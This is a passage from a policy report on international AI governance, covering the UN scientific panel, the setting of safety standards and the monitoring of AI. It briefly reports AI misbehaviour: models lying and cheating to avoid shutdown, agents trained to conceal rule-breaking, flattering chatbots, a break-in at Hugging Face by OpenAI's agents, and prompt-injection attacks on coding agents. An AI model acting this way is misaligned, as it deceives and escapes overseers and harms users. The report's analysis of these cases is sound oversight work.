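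The resolution does not require the UN or its member states to approve the panel's text. The General Assembly may question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content and that its report does not represent the UN's views. Governments still have some influence because they appoint the members and provide much of its funding. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027.

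### Findings of the July 2026 report

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July. Its main finding about opportunities is that AI brings benefits where people and institutions are ready to use it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat patients who had the disease. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households eat better when warnings of crop failure, based on weather data and satellite images, trigger aid before a crisis.

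A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye shows how much the design of an AI tool matters. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than students with no AI, and those with a tutor that gave only guided hints did 127 per cent better. Practice scores alone would have missed a harm that appeared when the researchers later assessed what the students had learned. Those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, while the guided tutor reduced this harm.

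Language is a more basic obstacle. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel estimates that over 1,000 neglected languages already have the digital and social foundations developers would need to include them. A poorer country can learn more from findings like these than from a general growth forecast, because they identify something that a donor or ministry could pay for.

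The economic evidence is weaker. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, though differences in the studies' methods and samples could also explain the gap.

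The panel finds that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The panel also reports that models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. It finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

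Other harms are already widespread. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have contributed to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Adjusting a model after its main training can make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as effectively as true ones.

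Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of that risk poorly understood. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but little evidence about whether they work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, went too far in a United Nations press release that called the unequal benefits of AI "independently verified", because the panel compiled and weighed other people's studies without repeating them.

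### Evidence that may come too late

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes a dilemma for governments. They need evidence to regulate AI well, yet conclusive proof may arrive only after the best chance to act has passed. One reason is that AI is changing quickly. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old study describes agents that could handle tasks only an eighth to a third as long as current agents can.

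A simple calculation shows when waiting for proof is a mistake. Let a precaution cost *c*, let the harm it would prevent cost *H*, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays *c*. If it waits for proof, it pays for the precaution only if the danger is real, but by then it can no longer avoid a share *r* of the harm. The expected cost of waiting is *p*(*c* + *rH*), so acting now is cheaper when

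*p* > *c*/(*c* + *rH*).

Suppose *c* = 1 and *H* = 100. If a fifth of the harm becomes unavoidable during the wait, the government should act once it thinks the danger is more than about 5 per cent likely. If only a hundredth does, it should wait until it thinks the danger is more likely than not. If none does, it should always wait. The government therefore needs to estimate how much of a possible disaster a later response could still prevent, as well as how large the disaster could be.

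This reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone who wants a restriction can describe a vast harm and call it irreversible. It also leaves out the benefits that a delay would withhold, such as the screening in India, unless *c* includes them. Shared research can test whether a claimed harm is plausible and how quickly it would become irreversible, and it can find less burdensome precautions. For example, a duty to report test results is less burdensome than a ban and easier to withdraw if the danger turns out to be small.

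### The International AI Safety Report

At least one other international group had assessed AI before the panel did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, is the second edition in a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts took part. The table compares the latest edition with the panel's report.

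| | UN panel's preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 independent experts under Bengio as chair |
| Role of governments | Appoint the panel and question its co-chairs | 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser |
| Control of the text | The panel | The experts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
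| Method | Synthesis of existing research | Synthesis of existing research |
| Between editions | Thematic briefs | Key updates |

The nominated advisers gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026), and the report endorses no policy. Its organisers acknowledge AI's benefits but focus on identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them. The series also has a quicker format for new developments. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management three months before the full edition.

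The Safety Report suits a regulator who wants to know how well current safeguards work. The UN panel is more useful to a health or education ministry, and its wider membership gives countries that do not produce AI more reason to trust it. A government that finds the same warning in both should not treat this as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report repeatedly, including as its source for the evidence dilemma.

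### Joint technical research

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine the work of an AI laboratory. Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that could fill part of this gap. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. It would have a large supply of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that build them. Leading researchers would work there on making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The project could include companies and civil society groups as well as governments.

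Ho and colleagues see two main difficulties. First, the project might take safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence systems during development, though temporary postings would reduce that loss. Second, people who can study a model closely may also be able to copy it or work out how to reproduce it. To limit this risk, the project could admit fewer members, divide information between teams, and let researchers run approved experiments without direct access to the model. But a rival state excluded from the project would have little reason to believe its results.

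Existing programmes are smaller. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund began with about £15 million, while the panel estimates that the leading AI companies now have annual revenues of more than $70 billion. The fund pools money and computing power across borders, but it doesn't put researchers from rival states in one laboratory.

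BigScience, an international consortium of more than a thousand researchers, went further and built a model together. It trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. The panel calls BLOOM a landmark precedent for open-source AI. Anyone can study the inside of an open model without a company's permission, which makes it useful for safety research. But findings from an open model may not hold for a more capable private one, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. BigScience is better evidence that scientists can cooperate across borders than that rival governments would share their most sensitive work.

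Rivals can decide which research to share by considering what each result would newly enable a recipient to do. Evidence of failure is among the safest things to share. If an experiment shows that a common training method trains agents to conceal rule-breaking, other developers gain a reason to avoid the method but learn little about building a stronger agent. Research on safeguards for languages with little training data is also fairly safe to share. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages, and a remedy would protect users without making the models much more capable.

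Sharing test questions requires more care. A model can memorise the answers to published tests during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. A rival that received the questions could train its model to answer them. Researchers can share the method and the scoring rules while a body that both sides trust holds the questions.

Some results are dangerous to share. An AI model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a team can give a software maker the details needed for a patch without releasing the model. A full record of how a model helped with a biological weapon in a test would include part of the instructions for making one, so the researchers could publish the overall score and the test procedure but restrict access to the transcripts.

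Methods of control are the hardest to classify. An agent that reliably follows instructions is less likely to escape its operators, but it is also more useful to an army. Research on reliability can make deployment both safer and faster. Even so, the case for sharing is strong if Gan's simulation is roughly right. In that simulation, catastrophe became much less likely when the follower adopted part of the leader's safety research. Governments would still have to judge how much each method adds to a rival's power, and they may disagree.

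### Politics and speed

The United States opposed the UN panel. Its representative, quoted by the Inquirer, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection of members lacked transparency. The first complaint exaggerates the panel's role, because the panel has no authority and makes no binding recommendations. The second complaint is stronger. The UN published criteria for candidates, but an outsider cannot easily tell why the reviewers chose these 40 people over the other 2,560 or so.

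In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a dispute over government influence on the panel. Developing countries wanted some government guidance over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would make its rules.

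At the IPCC, by contrast, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They can use this process to weaken the text, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised. It is also difficult for them to disown findings whose wording they have approved. The AI panel avoids this bargaining, but governments do not commit to its findings in the same way. The ozone assessment panels are another precedent for linking science to an agreement.

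Approval and review also take time. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel's thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny but let it respond to events. In September, it announced a brief on that summer's Hugging Face break-in in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

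The panel's speed may have made its report less useful as a record of scientific disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel presents a smooth consensus although its mandate also covers disagreements. The panel states in the report that no member need endorse every point, but it does not identify the disputed ones. The critics want the panel to publish its method, set out minority views and use consistent language for degrees of confidence. This need not take much longer, because a panel of forty can often record a disagreement faster than it can negotiate a consensus.

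### Company evidence and conflicts of interest

The panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The criticism is fair, but if the panel rejected all such evidence, it could say little about the newest models. In the short term, it would do better to state who produced each important result and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it. In the longer run, assessors need independent research, which requires the access that the AI Safety Project was meant to negotiate.

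Companies also have knowledge that an assessment needs. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed confining most industry input to an advisory council that would include both small firms and large developers, with a second council for civil society. It also suggested letting up to three specialists with industry ties join each working group. That design would have preserved access to industry knowledge while making it clearer whom each participant represented.

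The founding resolution requires panel members to disclose their conflicts of interest, but does not require them to do so publicly. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had published no declarations for individual members. It had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues did not regard this as evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

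The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that any finding was wrong, and four days earlier the panel had published a severe assessment of a failure at OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with simple favouritism. But funding can have subtler effects, such as influencing which subjects a panel examines first. Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members, and that the panel had not explained how it chose its priorities.

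Other scientific bodies offer models for reform. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, while the IPCC has a standing committee review interests in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish its members' declarations in full, have a committee that can exclude a member from a discussion, and use pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular output. They also disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Readers can consider that when judging the argument, but they cannot consider interests that the panel keeps private.

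### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the UN panel's wording hides the people who build AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that serves "human-defined objectives". The OECD's 2023 revision dropped "human-defined" and allowed for implicit objectives. The EU's 2024 AI Act used similar wording but kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The panel's definition describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design.

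Salvaggio thinks this matters because countries without their own AI researchers may copy the definition into policy. If officials think of flattery as a habit that chatbots developed, they may overlook the companies that rewarded flattering answers in training and then released the product. Salvaggio sees the same fault in the panel's statement that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, since developers set the goals and incentives that produce such behaviour.

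The criticism of the definition is persuasive, but the claim that the panel erases responsibility goes too far. The panel writes that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and traces it to choices about training and deployment. It also notes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and calls for legal incentives for them to build safer systems. Developers can be responsible for an agent and still not intend or foresee everything it does, and a government needs to know about that unexpected behaviour even when it knows whom to hold liable. A revised definition could mention the people who choose a system's objectives and training and still acknowledge that the results may surprise them.

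## Setting common standards

Once research has shown that AI models can help someone make a biological weapon, developers and regulators still have to decide how to test a model, who in the company must act on the result, and what result should stop a release. Each decision calls for a different type of standard.

A measurement standard specifies how to test something. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted guidance of this type, Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare models.

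A management standard specifies how an organisation should run a process, including who is responsible for a risk, which records staff must keep and how managers review failures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company can follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model.

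A performance standard states which results are acceptable. Governments have agreed on one for cars that keep themselves in lane. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, uses a model of an attentive human driver's reactions to work out which collisions the automated system must avoid.

This report treats measurement and performance standards separately because governments can agree on how to run a test long before they agree on a pass mark. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) groups the two together because they overlap, and adds categories for terminology and for connecting systems to one another.

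### Why pass marks are scarce

Standards committees began with terminology and then moved on to management. Fort found that much more work remained on measurement and performance. For frontier models, the hardest part of that work is setting pass marks.

A pass mark means little unless everyone runs the same test. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at each dangerous task in a test. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task would record 10 per cent, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success would record about 65 per cent. Under a limit of 50 per cent, the first evaluator could approve the model, but the second would have to reject it.

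Even with an agreed test, someone has to decide what result is acceptable. Road regulators can compare an automated car with an attentive driver. For help with a biological weapon, comparing a novice using the model with one using a search engine shows how much help the model adds, but not how much is tolerable. That depends on how many people might try, how well laboratories screen orders for genetic material, and how much the same model helps medical researchers, and governments will weigh these factors differently.

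Fort thinks that performance standards suit groups of like-minded countries that tolerate similar levels of risk. The United States and China might more easily agree on management standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. Companies also risk less under management standards, which take staff time, than under performance standards, which could keep a product off the market.

### From proposal to publication

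ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint sub-committee called SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. The sub-committee does not set its own agenda, so work starts only when a member makes a proposal. If a national standards body proposed an international standard for the biology test, the text would normally pass through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual voting time |
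|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start and name experts to do the work | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No vote |
| Committee | National bodies comment and look for consensus | 8 weeks or more |
| Enquiry | The wider membership votes on a full draft, after about 8 weeks for translation | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members accept or reject the final text, a vote they can sometimes skip | 8 weeks |
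| Publication | Editors issue the standard | No vote |

An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, because experts write drafts alongside their normal jobs and work through comments from many countries. Voting and translation alone take about 48 weeks, even if the experts fully agree on the text.

Leading developers release new models every few months. If the compute they use for training keeps doubling every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. If a proposed standard set its threshold at the size of the largest training run, and publication took three years, the largest run would by then be 64 times the threshold. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, so by the first revision the gap would be about 65,000-fold. A committee can start a revision sooner, as Fort notes, but it must then draft and vote on that revision too.

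Other standards bodies have different weaknesses. Fort regards the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as too dominated by American participants to be truly international. Critics of the ITU complain of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals, and several major US companies have left its standards work.

### Faster routes

A code of practice is quicker to produce than an ISO standard because a government can appoint the drafters, set a deadline and publish the code without a vote by dozens of national bodies. Government safety institutes can also set common methods. They employ people who test models, and a few institutes can agree on a method without waiting for an ISO committee.

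Choosing members involves a trade-off. Fort gives a group of the 2024 Seoul Declaration's signatories, mostly rich democracies, high ratings for expertise and keeping pace with AI but a low rating for legitimacy. A globally inclusive group gets the opposite ratings. A group built around the United States and China rates high on expertise and in the middle on pace and legitimacy. Fort suggests using all three groups, each for different subjects, and having the institutes keep the results consistent.

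The third route starts inside companies. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and other developers wrote similar frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks, and the EU later made a written safety framework part of its code for general-purpose AI. This gave regulators a practice that developers had already tried, but it also meant that the public rule started from the companies' own ideas about what a safety policy should contain.

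### The EU's code and its harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act, the main current test of these routes, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

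Most of that chapter is a management standard. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Under the code, each company is asked to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

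Drafting the code quickly left some of its wording unclear. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a legal analysis of this one commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and provides a checklist. Clarifying a code this way is still faster than reopening an international standard.

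For high-risk AI systems, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023. According to a Council of the EU timetable, the first deadline was April 2025, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), nearly 41 months after the request.

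EN 18286 is also a management standard. It sets out how providers of high-risk systems should run the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, moving the main deadline for high-risk systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for a second group to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A recital in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) cites the delayed preparation of standards. Legislatures that leave technical detail to standards bodies may therefore have to delay their own laws when the standards are late.

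### How a voluntary text gains force

Law is the most direct route to common standards. Under the EU AI Act's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, authorities must presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. The code for general-purpose models works similarly but has a weaker legal effect, and harmonised standards could eventually replace it.

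This gives companies a strong reason to follow the text, but only if someone enforces the underlying law. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

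Governments can use procurement to promote AI standards without passing a new law. A health ministry, for example, can require its AI suppliers to hold a certificate showing that they meet a standard. Insurers can also encourage companies to follow a recognised standard by refusing to cover those that don't, or by charging them more. However, insurers have so few records of large losses from AI that they can't easily tell which standards reduce such losses.

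When a country makes compliance with a standard a condition of sale, foreign companies must also meet it to sell there. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so an ISO text can end up in the law of countries that had little part in writing it.

Standards also matter in court, where a judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can compare its conduct with a published standard. The comparison helps the claimant if the developer ignored the standard, and the developer if it complied. This route is less certain in Europe than it might have been, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls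 for legislation.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration on frontier AI at a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press reports initially counted six governments and ten companies.

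The declaration has three main commitments:

| Commitment | What the signatories promise or support | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation and risk management | A common framework with shared technical standards; publication of non-sensitive test findings in one format; a public repository | Who writes the standards and by when; which findings are sensitive; how much risk is too much |
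| Responsibility and accountability | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; disclosure of capabilities and known risks; the means to shut models down, including during training and internal use | What applies where no such standards exist; when outside evaluators get access; what should trigger a shutdown |
| Information sharing and early warning | Confidential channels for whistleblowers; closer alignment on how to classify and report serious incidents | Whether a new mechanism for cooperation is needed, and what it would cover |

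The shutdown promise is among the most specific, and it covers unreleased models. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could keep its present arrangements and still claim to comply. The public repository "could encompass" test protocols and results, but it doesn't have to include them.

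The promise to follow standards set by national authorities requires different things in different countries. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The text sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties.

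A declaration can still be a useful first draft. The one Canada signed remains open to new signatories (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), and the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Signatories could agree on a format for test results without settling how much risk is acceptable, and doing so would be early evidence that they mean to act.

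### Making tests comparable

The declaration gives part of this work to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

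The network runs joint tests to learn how to standardise them. It held its first exercise in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in Korean, and an institute without Korean speakers could easily miss the difference.

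*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, which covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they plan and use tools over many steps. Two institutes can get different scores for the same agent if one gives it more time, better tools or a more realistic task. Joint testing helps them find out which of these choices matter enough to standardise.

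By February 2026 the network had enough common ground to publish a statement of agreed points and open questions, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a member of the network, also links to a best-practice document from the network in its account of the network's work that year (UK AISI, 2026). Neither document is binding, and the network does not approve or reject models.

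The network's membership limits what comparable tests can achieve. China is not a member, so the network does not give Chinese and American developers a common testing method. The United States is a member, but the UK AISI does not name it among the nine participants in the agent exercise. NIST says CAISI will use the network to advocate for American interests as well as sound measurement. Such advocacy would not necessarily distort the science, but other members may want to know when a preferred method also suits a particular country's companies.

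### Wider markets and a floor under competition

Common standards can spread AI's benefits by reducing repeated testing. If five countries each require a different safety test and each test costs $2 million, a developer pays $10 million to sell in all of them. If all five accept the same test, the developer pays $2 million and may decide that the smaller markets are worth entering. This saving depends on mutual recognition, where each country accepts results from the others' testers. A regulator that distrusts a foreign laboratory may still require its own test, even if the two countries' standards are worded identically.

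Europe's experience shows how hard it is to set common standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, already existed when the EU needed a quality standard for high-risk AI. But it has no counterpart to the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities, according to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), a presentation by BSI, the British standards body. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has more work to do before it can rely on the European standard.

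Common standards also help organisations that adopt AI. A district hospital can't examine a model's training or hire specialists to attack it in search of flaws. A recognised test lets the hospital rely on someone else's work, provided that the test resembles how the hospital will use the model. For example, a good score in English is little evidence that a model will advise patients well in Kinyarwanda.

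A common standard can stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting safety. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival in capability could maintain a safety level of only 0.1 out of 1 without falling behind, which left a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose a standard requires both to keep safety at 0.6 or above. The runner-up can no longer win by going lower, so the leader can use its lead to raise its own safety above the standard, to 0.7, without being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent.

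If the standard binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50 per cent, which is lower than 90 per cent. But the leader loses to a rival whose success it considers as bad as a disaster, so it has good reason to reject a standard that applies to it alone. This is partly why the absence of the United States and China from the Paris Declaration matters so much.

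The model makes safety look easier to standardise than it is. A real standard covers only what its drafters know how to specify. A company under pressure can pass the required test while cutting work that nobody measures.

### Capture, lock-in and missing countries

The companies that must follow a standard often help to write it. According to a Corporate Europe Observatory count reported in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards represented corporate or consultancy interests, and 9 per cent represented civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also complained to the European Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. In November 2026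 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

When the campaign group asked the Commission about the missing minutes and participant lists, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) replied that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of a code of conduct that every CEN-CENELEC participant must respect. Outside groups also take part. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* notes that 17 organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, have partner or liaison status with the committee. But commenting on a draft gives a group less power than voting on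 it, and without names and minutes, outsiders cannot judge who influenced a text.

Excluding companies from the committee would remove many of the people who know how frontier models work. Limiting what the committee decides is a better safeguard against industry capture. Article 17 had already fixed the subjects that EN 18286 must cover, so industry experts could influence the method but could not drop incident reporting. Capture would be more dangerous if a legislature asked the same committee to choose how much risk the public should bear.

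Standardising too early may also lock in a poor test, because companies that have paid to comply will resist changing it. For example, on the software-flaw test that the UN panel cited, a maximum permitted score of 50 per cent would have excluded no system at first and the strongest ones about a year later. The scores alone would not show whether those systems were too dangerous to release or the test had become a poor guide to real attacks.

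Waiting for mature science also has a drawback, since developers are releasing models in the meantime. Standard-setters can reduce the risk of lock-in by describing the process, which changes slowly, in the main text and putting tasks and thresholds in an annex that a smaller technical group updates every few months. They can also give early standards an expiry date. Both measures require a government or institute to pay for regular revision, and the smaller group needs the same disclosure rules as the committee.

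Poorer countries often have little say in common standards. SC 42 includes Brazil, Egypt and India, and each delegation has an equal vote, but a vote is of limited use to a country that can't spare engineers for years of meetings. Kenya is the only African member of the measurement network, and Sierra Leone is the only African government on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small firm often has to pay to read rules it may have to follow.

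In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that standards bodies need to broaden access for low- and middle-income countries, so that standards are more legitimate and reflect different needs. They still prefer many overlapping groups to one central authority, because a varied system can adapt faster. This makes it easier to start work without universal agreement, but it also means poor countries have more meetings to attend. Paid places for experts, free access to texts and joint tests in more languages would help them take part. Rich countries have a practical reason to fund these measures, because a safeguard that fails in an untested language can endanger people anywhere.

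## Monitoring capabilities, incidents and compliance

An agreed test is of little use to a government unless someone runs it on each new model and reports the results. Companies now supply most of what outsiders know about AI capabilities and accidents, and no international body has the job of checking whether countries apply the rules they have agreed to.

### What models can do

Developers test their own models before release and choose what to publish, but they also let some outsiders test the models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning biology lab work and offensive hacking. These tests are timed to product launches, so they can miss a model that a company uses internally for months or never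 releases.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks that examining a model's final version is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may recognise that it is being tested. The risk depends partly on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And some of the worst behaviour may arise while a company is using a model internally. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, came from a much earlier stage of development than the version an outside tester would normally see.

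METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried assessing companies rather than individual model launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then published a joint report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. An international body that monitors capabilities might work similarly, though it would need a way to deal with companies that decline to take part.

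Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that a better harness, the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A monitor that records only a model's name and score could therefore mistake a better harness for a better model.

Monitors also have to decide when a rising score deserves attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But METR published the review in November, almost four months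 after the date it assessed, and developers may have had newer models by then.

### Where the computing power is

Nobody keeps a complete public list of the world's AI chips. Manufacturers know what they sold, cloud companies know who rents from them, and grid operators know how much electricity each large site draws. Private researchers combine company accounts, building permits and satellite images.

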